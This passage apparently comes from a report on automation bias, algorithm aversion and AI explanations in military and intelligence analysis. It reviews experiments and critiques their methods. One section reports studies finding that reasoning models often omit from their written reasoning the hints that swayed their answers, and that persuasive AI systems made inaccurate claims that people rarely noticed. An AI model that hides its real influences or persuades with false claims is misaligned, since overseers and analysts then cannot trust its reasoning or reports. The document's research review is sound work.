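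The students could have caught each wrong instruction by glancing at another part of the screen, although the joystick task left them little attention to spare. They estimated that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was actually right 94 per cent of the time. They still relied on it too much, so telling users that an aid makes mistakes may do little to change their behaviour.

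Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the results as a cause for alarm about cockpit design. The abstract of the 1999 paper also reports that the unaided students outperformed the others. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and cost about six on the other 12. It would therefore do more harm than good only if mistakes on those 12 mattered at least 1.8 times as much as mistakes on the rest. (The real loss was probably smaller than six. The unaided students had no wrong instructions to follow, and they seem to have received full marks for those events.)

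At the depot, mistakes could easily differ in importance by far more than that. If an aid helps the analyst count lorries but makes the analyst more likely to miss a launcher, it could improve the average score and still leave the minister worse informed.

### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) predicted that automation bias first rises and then falls as people learn about AI. People who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would rely on it too much, and people who know a lot would recognise both its uses and its limits.

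Researchers tested how people respond to machine advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and that this source had either been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained. Whether the recommendation was correct was decided at random.

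The results followed the predicted curve. Among people who received AI advice, those with the least AI knowledge, familiarity and experience changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with moderate levels and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

However, the curve measures how often people switched, and switching is the right response to good advice. We can't read a 20 per cent rate as aversion or a 25 per cent rate as bias without knowing how often the switches were improvements. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of the relevant switches by people with little AI background were corrections, rising to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This is better evidence than the curve that knowledge helps.

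The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The statistical model allowed for only one bend. It would be unwise to use the curve to decide how much training the depot analyst needs.

Confidence also mattered. Participants who got every practice round right later dropped their first answer to follow AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. This is reasonable because people who are bad at a task have more to gain from advice. Most participants were bad at this task, averaging 53 per cent in practice, when guessing would have scored 50.

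Descriptions of how well developers had tested the AI mainly influenced people who already trusted AI. People with below-average trust paid little attention to these descriptions, so a good test report may not win over a sceptical analyst.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. After five practice rounds, each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features could be completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

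The cadets changed their answers at a rate of 0.065, compared with 0.116 for the civilians. The cadets did so more often when the source was well tested (0.085) than when testing was still under way (0.046), while the civilians' rates were almost the same (0.117 and 0.114). Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made little difference to either group.

The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates, 0.14 for the cadets and 0.23 for the civilians, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why they are higher. The tables leave out trials without advice, but including those would lower the rates only to about 0.12 and 0.20. In both groups, the lower reported rate is about half the rate in the tables. Kahn and colleagues may have calculated the lower rates by counting only switches after one kind of advice, either right or wrong, and dividing by all the trials. On either measure,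 the cadets switched roughly 40 per cent less often than the civilians.

To separate good switches from bad ones, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could work out the right answer for themselves:

| Outcome | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
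| Followed right advice ("correct use") or rejected wrong advice, combined | 267 (51.7%) | 731 (45.9%) |
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |

The aversion figures are probably far too high. They make aversion look like a much bigger problem than bias, and the cadets no better than anyone else at avoiding it. The 236 cadets had 1,180 easier rounds between them, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 trials. The table has 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft and received the same answer from the AI would count as averse for not changing it. Since cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice, this must have happened often. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but that would have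 left far fewer than 516.

The comparison of automation bias is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (margin of error 4.4 to 12.1 per cent) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3 per cent), after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The two ranges do not overlap.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives this explanation little support, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they accounted for which group a person belonged to.

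The timing of the tests is another problem, because the civilians took theirs in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many young people had used chatbots and seen them make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft was no easier in 2025, which is true, but people's willingness to accept an AI's advice may have changed. They also argue that the average person's understanding of AI had not changed much, though they partly attribute the cadets' higher scores for AI background to greater exposure since 2022. Testing a new group of civilians would settle whether the timing mattered. The groups also differed in that the cadets had all won places at one selective American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

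Identifying an aircraft from three features is also much simpler than judging why an army has moved. The cadets could compare the picture with a guide, but analysts have no such guide to the purpose of a build-up. Every participant also had to answer before seeing the advice, which is a proposed remedy for automation bias. The depot analyst may see "attack preparation" before forming any view, so the experiment could understate the problem. The experiment also couldn't measure omission errors.

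Cadets also differ from officers. Years of service might teach an officer where a system fails, or might build up trust that is no longer justified. Brookings' *Trust but verify* questioned senior officers directly at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but what officers say about trust may differ from how they handle a doubtful recommendation on duty. Hood's experiments with intelligence staff are closer to the analyst's job.

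### Distrust when lives are at stake

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested a larger military group on a graver decision, whether to approve a strike. They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

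It is debatable whether this was algorithm aversion in the strict sense. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2025) describes a "softer" form, in which people prefer human judgement without clear evidence about whether humans or algorithms perform better. Its listed causes include a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction against judgement by algorithms, and a belief that certain human experts have unique knowledge. That belief is sometimes correct, as an intelligence officer may know something about a building that is missing from the system's data. It may also be appropriate to demand more from an unfamiliar machine when a mistake would kill bystanders.

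The result also seems to conflict with press reports from Gaza. A reader commented on Schneier on Security that the paper itself mentions reports that operators approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli AI system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty decisions were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. But the reports and the experiment could both be right, because a participant considering a few imaginary strikes is in a very different situation from an operator who has hundreds of targets waiting and a commander who wants decisions.

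People may also disregard an aid. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* describes realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. The findings suggested that people may not consider an aid's data at all, although researchers usually assume that they will give it some consideration. An agency that worries only about its analysts trusting the depot model too much should first check that they use it.

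### Anchors, frames and false alarms

An aid can influence people's judgement through anchoring and framing. In anchoring, a person's final estimate stays close to the first figure they saw, even if that figure was uninformative. In framing, people respond differently to the same choice when it is described as a loss instead of a gain. A display that reads "67 per cent chance of attack" supplies an anchor, and "33 per cent chance of no attack" would express the same forecast in a different frame.

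Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, studied both effects with a puzzle. They asked 397 people to find the best combination of two dials, each with 24 settings, by trying combinations and seeing how each scored. Participants did two puzzles alone, then two with an AI helper that controlled one dial. Half saw their scores as points gained, and the others as points lost. Half also knew the best possible score, which served as the anchor.

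With the helper, people tried fewer combinations (30 on average over two puzzles, down from 43) and did slightly worse. Most of the decline came from people in the loss frame, who tried about 20 fewer combinations and scored lower. People in the gain frame tried about six fewer and did as well as before. People who didn't know the best possible score tried about 19 fewer combinations with the helper. Those who knew it tried about six fewer, but still did slightly worse.

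Gurney and colleagues suspect that some participants expected too much of the helper. This fits the timing, since effort fell most sharply when the helper arrived. But the helper was deliberately simple, and participants gave up a dial to it, so the helper itself may have caused some of the decline. The puzzles with the helper also always came last, when participants may have been bored. If the finding carries over to intelligence work, it is awkward, because warning an analyst about the consequences of missing an attack puts the task in a loss frame, and participants in this experiment cut their own search most in that frame.

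In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao tested a more familiar kind of anchor, a machine's estimate of the chance of war. In a simulated crisis, 113 people saw 25 warning indicators and had under two minutes to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike on North Korea. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. The assessment was based only on the same 25 indicators, so participants could see all the evidence behind it.

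Participants practised on four scenarios and learned the outcome of each. In the fifth, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first. Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched a strike, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI. The AI's figure also raised their own estimates of the risk. Four correct results were weak grounds for so much trust, since an AI that was right only half the time would get four in a row about once in 16 attempts.

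A third group had seen the AI fail badly in one of the practice scenarios, and only 9.1 per cent of them launched. Tao concludes that seeing the failure protected them from automation bias, but the final warning was false, so anyone who had stopped listening to the AI altogether would have done equally well. The experiment would also have needed a true warning to distinguish restored judgement from algorithm aversion.

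The numbers behind the percentages are also small, at 11 launches among 35 people, three among 34 and four among 44. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and nobody received the same advice from a human expert, so the 31.4 per cent may partly reflect deference to any confident adviser. Tao also gave the scenarios to language models. GPT-4, now long out of date, launched in none of ten runs without the AI's advice and in four of ten with advice from a reliable AI. Asking a second model to review the first one's verdict may therefore reproduce the bias it is supposed to correct.

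### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Two American air-defence disasters show how an organisation's rules can encourage either kind of mistake. The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot both detect and track aircraft and missiles, guide missiles to intercept them, and can fire without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues that the Army taught its crews to favour the machine, while the Navy favoured the human.

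During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and crews remembered the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator gave the required confirmation of the target. Operators' over-trust in the system was only part of the cause. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who later led the effort to improve operators' vigilance, describes a complex mix of human and machine failures.

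In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Their ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier.

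Navy practice gave people the main role in identifying aircraft, but that did not always mean caution. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction. It also told crews who were short of time to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if it did not return the correct signal. The manual appeared after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it can't explain what that crew did, but it shows that distrusting a machine can also lead to a hasty decision to fire.

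The two cases show that having a person confirm the output is a weak safeguard when that person lacks the time or the independent evidence to disagree with it. They can't show which policy is safer, because that would require knowing how often each led crews to the right decision, and decisions that go well rarely prompt an inquiry.

A machine's classification can also reduce the time available to check it. According to Army guidance, a Patriot crew had very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile. A real missile does require a quick decision, but a false classification creates the same urgency and leaves the crew less time to discover the mistake. The label "attack preparation" can have the same effect at the depot. Once the minister's office hears it, the office may want an answer within the hour, and the analyst loses the time set aside for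 checking the label.

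## Whether explanations help

The depot analyst has an hour to decide whether to forward the label "attack preparation", and the software has an "Explain" button. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) collected incidents in which people gained or lost trust in an AI system used in intelligence work, and found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors. But an explanation can increase people's trust in a system without making it more accurate.

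People use the word "explanation" for three different things, and the button might produce any of them:

- A view into the model. For a very simple model this could be its complete list of rules. For a large one it might be a reading of the numbers inside it while it processed the image.
- A justification produced afterwards. The model, or a separate program, composes an account of the output once the output exists, such as "the label reflects the concentration of armour and fuel".
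- Evidence the analyst can check, such as boxes drawn around particular vehicles, or the reference numbers of two intercepts.

A view into the model and a justification are both claims about the model, and they are faithful if they match what produced the output. Checkable evidence is a claim about the depot. If the software points to bridging vehicles under a net, the analyst can zoom in to check, and if the vehicles are there, it hardly matters whether they influenced the label. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may show only that the model responded to tanks, which would also be present in an exercise.

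### Dividing a score among the parts of an image

Hughes and colleagues name two techniques, LIME and SHAP, that can help people understand how a model reached a decision. Both change the input and record how the output changes. SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

Suppose the depot model scores images from 0 to 100 for attack preparation and gives the latest one 90. The image has two notable features, the tanks and the long shadows of a low winter sun. The software makes copies with one or both features blanked out and runs the model on each:

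| Left in the image | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Tanks only | 20 |
| Shadows only | 30 |
| Tanks and shadows | 90 |

Putting the tanks back first raises the score by 10 points, from 10 to 20. Putting them back after the shadows raises it by 60, from 30 to 90. SHAP credits the tanks with the average, 35. For the shadows the two figures are 20 and 70, so they get 45. The credits add up to 80, the full rise from 10 to 90. With more features, the software averages over every possible order:

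φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature *i*, *n* is the number of features, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the image contains only the features in the set *S*. The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

The result is useful because it shows the analyst that the model responds more to shadows than to tanks, perhaps because the attacks in its training data happened in winter. But it doesn't show how the two features work together. A different model might score the same four images 10, 45, 55 and 90, and its credits would also be 35 and 45. On a cloudy day, with tanks but no shadows, the first model would score 20 and the second 45, even though their explanations of the sunny image were identical.

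*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) shows that this weakness is general. For reasonably rich types of model, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model would behave on a changed input. Someone with a specific question can often do better by testing the model directly, in this case on cloudy images.

There are practical difficulties too. The software has to fill the blanked-out area with something, and a tank-shaped grey patch may itself affect the score. An image divided into 20 regions has more than a million possible copies, so the software tests a sample and estimates the rest. The coloured overlay that usually presents the result shows none of this. Saliency maps, which highlight what matters in a picture, have a similar problem. According to *AI and system developers*, from CREST, a British centre for research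 on security threats, users find these maps intuitive but may draw conclusions from them that don't match how the system performs.

### A language model's written reasoning

A language model explains itself in sentences, which seem similar to a colleague's reasons. It produces them one fragment at a time, calculating which fragment is likely to come next from all the text so far, including the question, the documents and its own earlier output. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so the working becomes part of the input and can affect the answer. If the analyst asks for reasons after the answer has appeared, the model's reply cannot have affected that answer. In both cases, the text does not record the network's calculations, and something the text never mentions can determine the answer.

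Researchers can test for this by introducing a known influence on the model's answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. At the depot, a supervisor's email saying "looks like an attack to me" could act as such a hint, while the written reasoning discussed only tanks and fuel.

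Much newer models have replaced both of these. A model can also use a hint without writing anything down. But Emmons and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, found that when a task was hard enough for a model to need its written working, the model struggled to hide what it was doing. So the working behind a complicated comparison of railway timetables is probably a better guide to how the model reached its answer than three sentences justifying a label.

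An agent can also explain accurately how it reached a wrong conclusion. The agents that received altered satellite data may well have based their conclusions on exactly the records they cited. Their written reasoning was still worth reading, because in one run it included a conflicting record from a second satellite that the agent ignored in its conclusion.

### What analysts need from an explanation

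In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) consulted people involved in British intelligence work about machine learning. According to UKAuthority, a public-sector technology news site, its report found that technical explanations tended to focus on mathematics, while how analysts handle an output depends heavily on their working context. The report recommended fitting explanations to the reader's expertise, because a data scientist, an analyst and an oversight body need different things. It also recommended having analysts help test models and their user interfaces, adopting a standard vocabulary for discussing machine learning, and making data scientists available to support analysts. Anna Knack, the lead author, said the difficulty was presenting the right amount of technical information about a model's performance to keep the user's trust at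 an appropriate level.

Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, interviewed six experienced analysts and concluded that analysts must be able to inspect and verify what a system gives them, because they have to be able to explain the evidence behind their own claims. Telling the minister's office that "the model scored it 90" does not explain that evidence.

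CREST's *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis* describes explanation as a process in which two parties establish common ground. They have to agree on which features matter and why, and the "why" has three levels. At the depot, the lowest level would be that tanks, fuel trucks and heavy radio traffic often appear together. The next is a belief about why they do, such as that armoured units need fuel and orders before they move. The highest is a policy that justifies the belief and connects it to action, such as warning the minister when these signs appear. A SHAP overlay barely reaches the lowest level because it lists features without giving any reason they belong together. CREST also recommends that explanations include relevant causes, suit the audience, allow the recipient to take part and, where necessary, help with future actions.

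An analyst who takes part can correct the machine as well as question it. In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, Preece and Cerutti (2019) pair explainability with "tellability", a system's capacity to accept knowledge from its users. For example, the depot analyst might tell the system that this army exercises there every October. Preece and Cerutti consider explanations especially important in coalitions, where people without technical training may have to use a partner's unfamiliar sensors.

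No single format can meet all these needs. Sheh and Monteath (2026) propose classifying each application's explanation requirements by source, depth and scope, then matching them to what a machine-learning technique can provide. Hughes and colleagues say analysts need accurate citations to verify information from language models. They also warn that checking outputs by hand could cancel out the time the machine saved.

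### Hood's counting experiments

Most experiments on explanations use students or online workers, but Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, recruited intelligence staff. Hood worked at America's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and did the research as a fellow of the National Intelligence University.

For the imagery task, 75 analysts counted the four-door cars in four blurry satellite images, where two-door cars and hatchbacks looked much the same. Two other analysts had agreed on the correct counts beforehand. Participants also received a count from what they believed was an AI agent running six algorithms. Half saw only its recommended number. The others saw a table of statistics and estimates for six models, and learned to pick the model with the lowest values on two measures of how well it fitted the data.

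Of the 75 analysts, 47 finished. Those given the detailed table were off by an average of 3.94 cars, compared with 6.06 for those given only the number. The difference was statistically significant, but Hood overstates its size. He reports an effect of 3.35 standard deviations, which would be extraordinary, but he appears to have divided by the standard error rather than the standard deviation. His test results imply an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is still substantial.

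Analysts with the table did not follow the AI's advice measurably more than analysts without it. Hood measured reliance by how far each answer fell from the AI's number. The average distance was 5.01 with the table and 6.01 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the text task, 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the same agency counted spelling and grammar mistakes in four passages. This time everybody learned about both formats. Half could choose their format, and 68.1 per cent of them took the simpler one. Hood assigned a format to the rest. Of those with a choice, 88.7 per cent finished the task, compared with 45.2 per cent of those without. The averages below show how far people's counts were from the correct number.

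| Format | With a choice | Without a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | 3.35 (38 finished) | 4.83 (14 finished) |
| Detailed table | 3.46 (17 finished) | 3.04 (14 finished) |

People who had to use the number alone did worst, and the other three groups did about equally well. Hood concludes that letting people choose the format may matter more than adding an explanation.

These figures come from the appendix to Hood's study. The main text gives average errors of 3.30 with the table and 3.90 without, but it gives the same two figures for how much people felt they had relied on the AI. The appendix shows that they belong to the question about reliance, so they were probably copied into the passage on errors by mistake. The appendix figures for errors still support the conclusion that the table improved accuracy. The results on perceived reliance are less clear. In one appendix table, people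 reported more reliance with the bare number, and in another they reported more with the detailed table, apparently because somebody swapped the labels. The study also contradicts itself on whether the detailed format made analysts in the imagery task dislike the AI less or more.

The design raises bigger doubts. Hood made up the statistical table, so it didn't explain how the cars had been counted. It also didn't mark which cars the AI had included, which an analyst would need to know to check the count. In the sample that participants saw, the six models' estimates ranged from 4 to 26. Such a wide range gave participants a good reason to count carefully, so the table may have helped by revealing disagreement. That would be a useful finding, but it would not show that explanations help.

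The advice was also artificial, because Hood drew each recommendation at random from a range centred on the correct answer. This kept the advice from favouring either group, but the experiment can't show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, because nothing in the table indicated which recommendations were close. Centring the advice on the correct answer also weakens the measure of reliance, since someone who ignored the AI and counted accurately would tend to end up near its number anyway. Asking for an answer before and after the advice would have separated reliance from accurate counting.

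Dropout may also have affected the results. In the imagery task, 42 per cent of those with the table dropped out, against 32 per cent of those without. The gap could be chance, but if the table drove away the less patient analysts, the ones who remained would have counted better in any format. In the text task, only 28 of the 62 people without a choice of format finished, so each of their two averages comes from only 14 people. Those with a choice picked their own format, so comparing the two groups they formed gives little evidence about the formats.

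The completion rates are the strongest result, because Hood randomly chose who got a choice and dropping out was the outcome being measured. But the people without a choice had just learned about an option they couldn't have. In the imagery task, where nobody knew about a second format, 63 per cent finished. Although the tasks differed, some of the gap between people with and without a choice may come from annoyance at being refused one rather than from the benefits of having one.

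### Film posters and self-rated expertise

Hood also ran two experiments on whether people who consider themselves experts respond differently to the way an AI presents its advice. He asked 103 online workers, and then another 157, to act as film executives and decide from invented posters which films to make. They earned five cents when they matched the majority of earlier participants and lost five cents when they didn't.

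Hood made some participants feel like experts by giving them tips that helped with a quiz, while the others got tips that didn't. In the first experiment, the "experts" rated their expertise at 5.14 out of 7 on average, and the rest rated theirs at 1.60. An AI agent called Artemis then gave advice in words ("it is likely this film would do well") or as a number ("a 75-percent probability"). For some participants, the format changed between the practice round and the real one.

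The "experts" hardly reacted to the change. In the first experiment, the other participants accepted an average of 4.91 recommendations when the format changed and 3.79 when it stayed the same. In the second, which included advice to cancel films as well as to make them, the averages were 4.52 and 3.85. The difference between the two groups' reactions narrowly missed statistical significance in the first experiment and narrowly reached it in the second.

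Hood had expected an inconsistent display to look like a fault and make people more wary. He suggests that people who felt out of their depth turned to the AI for certainty. They reported relying on it more, which he takes as evidence that they did so consciously. However, one of the questions asked whether they had accepted the AI's recommendation, so their answers partly restate what they did.

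The participants were online workers who had passed a short quiz, not experts, and their answers could be checked only against majority opinion. Still, the result is a reason for caution when a supplier redesigns a screen. If the depot model starts displaying "75 per cent" instead of "likely", an inexperienced analyst on the night shift might accept more of its labels even though the evidence is the same.

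### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Other experiments have tested how explanations affect people when the advice is wrong, which Hood's could not. Some found that explanations made over-reliance worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept its answer whether or not it was right. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that supporting details from a language model increased reliance on both its correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect ones when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

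In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues found conditions under which explanations helped. They ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. When the maze was hard, following a route highlighted as an explanation was much quicker than solving the maze, and people given this kind of explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to use.

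Most of this difference comes from how hard the explanation is to check. If a highlighted route runs through a wall, the reader can see the error in seconds. To check a paragraph about a law-school question, the reader practically has to solve the question, and so may be tempted to treat the paragraph as a sign of competence and move on. At the depot, "bridging vehicles in the north-east corner", with a box around them, takes ten seconds to check, while "The overall pattern of activity is consistent with attack preparation" would take all night. Time matters as well, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) expects explanations to affect decisions directly when people have enough time to review them.

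Mazes differ from intelligence questions because a route that reaches the exit proves the answer is right. Suppose the depot model supports its label with five facts, each linked to an image or intercept, and the analyst checks all five and finds them accurate. The analyst will feel much more confident. But if all five facts, like the fuel trucks, fit an exercise as well as an attack, they hardly favour either. The explanation has reduced the risk of a factual mistake but made the ambiguity harder to see.

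### Convincing explanations and reliable ones

Language models are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

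The AI systems wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits cut the AI's output from about 37 factual claims per conversation to about 12.

Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. People were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

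The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, although the AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters, by the study's figures, only about five. The effects also faded, and the AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That is too slow to help an analyst who has to report within the hour.

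These systems had instructions to persuade, and the participants were members of the public with no duty to check anything. An analyst's aid should have different instructions, and analysts know how to question a source. But assuming that training makes them immune would be risky, because participants had so little sense that anything was wrong with the false claims. Developers who judge explanations by user satisfaction may also unintentionally favour the persuasive ones.

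How convincing an explanation feels is poor evidence that it is right, and a long, detailed explanation may deserve more suspicion than a short one. Longer explanations also take longer to check. At two minutes per claim, 12 claims take 24 minutes, but 37 take 74 minutes, which is more time than the analyst has.

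## Procedures for challenging a machine's answer

The depot analyst has an hour to assess the label "attack preparation", and the explanation that comes with it is too long to check in that time. Rereading it would achieve little. Psychologists and intelligence services have developed better ways to challenge a conclusion, most of them before machines produced conclusions. The table lists six in the order an analyst would use them, with rough guesses at how long each would take in this case.

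| Step | Minutes | How it turns into routine |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the label | 3 | The analyst writes what the machine will probably say |
| List rival explanations | 7 | The same three appear every time |
| Ask what evidence would separate them | 10 | The analyst only rates evidence already in hand |
| Look for that evidence | 25 | The search covers whatever database is already open |
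| Consult a source that fails differently | 10 | A second model confirms the first |
| Revise, and record why | 5 | Every entry reads "consistent with reporting" |

### Judging before looking

An analyst can study the images with the machine's label hidden and write down an estimate, such as "exercise 80, attack 10, deception 10", before seeing the label. If the label matches the estimate, it gives the estimate some independent support. An analyst who has already seen the label may just be copying it. If the label differs, the analyst has to explain the difference and can't drift toward the label without noticing.

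Experiments give this step only partial support. The West Point cadets all answered before seeing advice, so their results can't show what difference answering first made. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays using an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Judging first therefore reduced reliance on the AI even when it was right, which helps only if people were relying on it too much.

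The written judgement can also become an anchor. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that people's existing beliefs significantly affected how they assessed new evidence. It probably helps to write the judgement as a probability, along with one fact that would change it. An analyst can lower "80 per cent likely to be an exercise" to 60 per cent without embarrassment, and so has less need to defend it than a flat "this is an exercise".

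Even when the label is hidden, the analyst's first judgement depends partly on the machine if the software that produced the label also chose which images to display.

### Listing the rivals

An analyst can write "deception" beside the classifier's two labels in seconds once somebody has thought of it. A language model can suggest more candidates, but it will miss some too. *HypoBench* (2025) tested how well models generate hypotheses from data, partly with data sets in which the researchers had planted patterns. As the problems got harder, the best combination of model and method recovered only 38.8 per cent of the planted patterns. Newer models may do better, but in the 2026 test with Arctic questions, models seldom noticed when the right answer was missing from a list.

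To avoid planting a hypothesis, the analyst should ask the model "What could explain these facts?" without labeling them. It also makes sense to list possible explanations before reading the model's, since a fluent set of five can tempt the analyst to stop looking for more.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, combines listing rival hypotheses with asking what evidence would distinguish them. The analyst puts the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then goes row by row, rating how well each item fits each hypothesis. In the version many analysts now learn, the ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses and adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least against it counts as the most likely.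 Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence and lists future signs to watch for.

Here is a small version for the depot, assuming that the analyst has found the freight booking:

| Evidence | Exercise | Attack | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and fuel trucks at the depot | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| More radio traffic | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Detector flags launch vehicles | −1 | +2 | +2 |
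| Wagons booked to take the tanks home | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−2** | **0** |

Reading along the rows of the table shows that the tanks, the fuel trucks and the radio traffic don't help to choose between the explanations, even though they probably take up most of the morning briefing.

The totals are less useful because ACH has no place to enter how likely the analyst thought each explanation was at the start. They rank deception first, since a good deception leaves no evidence to count against it. But the analyst began by thinking an exercise eight times as likely as a deception, and with the probabilities used earlier for the flag and the booking, the two end up level at about 48 per cent each.

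It also has no rule for overlapping evidence. If the analyst adds a row for a second detector that copies the first, exercise drops to −2, level with attack, although the second detector adds no new information. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see.

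### Does the method improve judgement?

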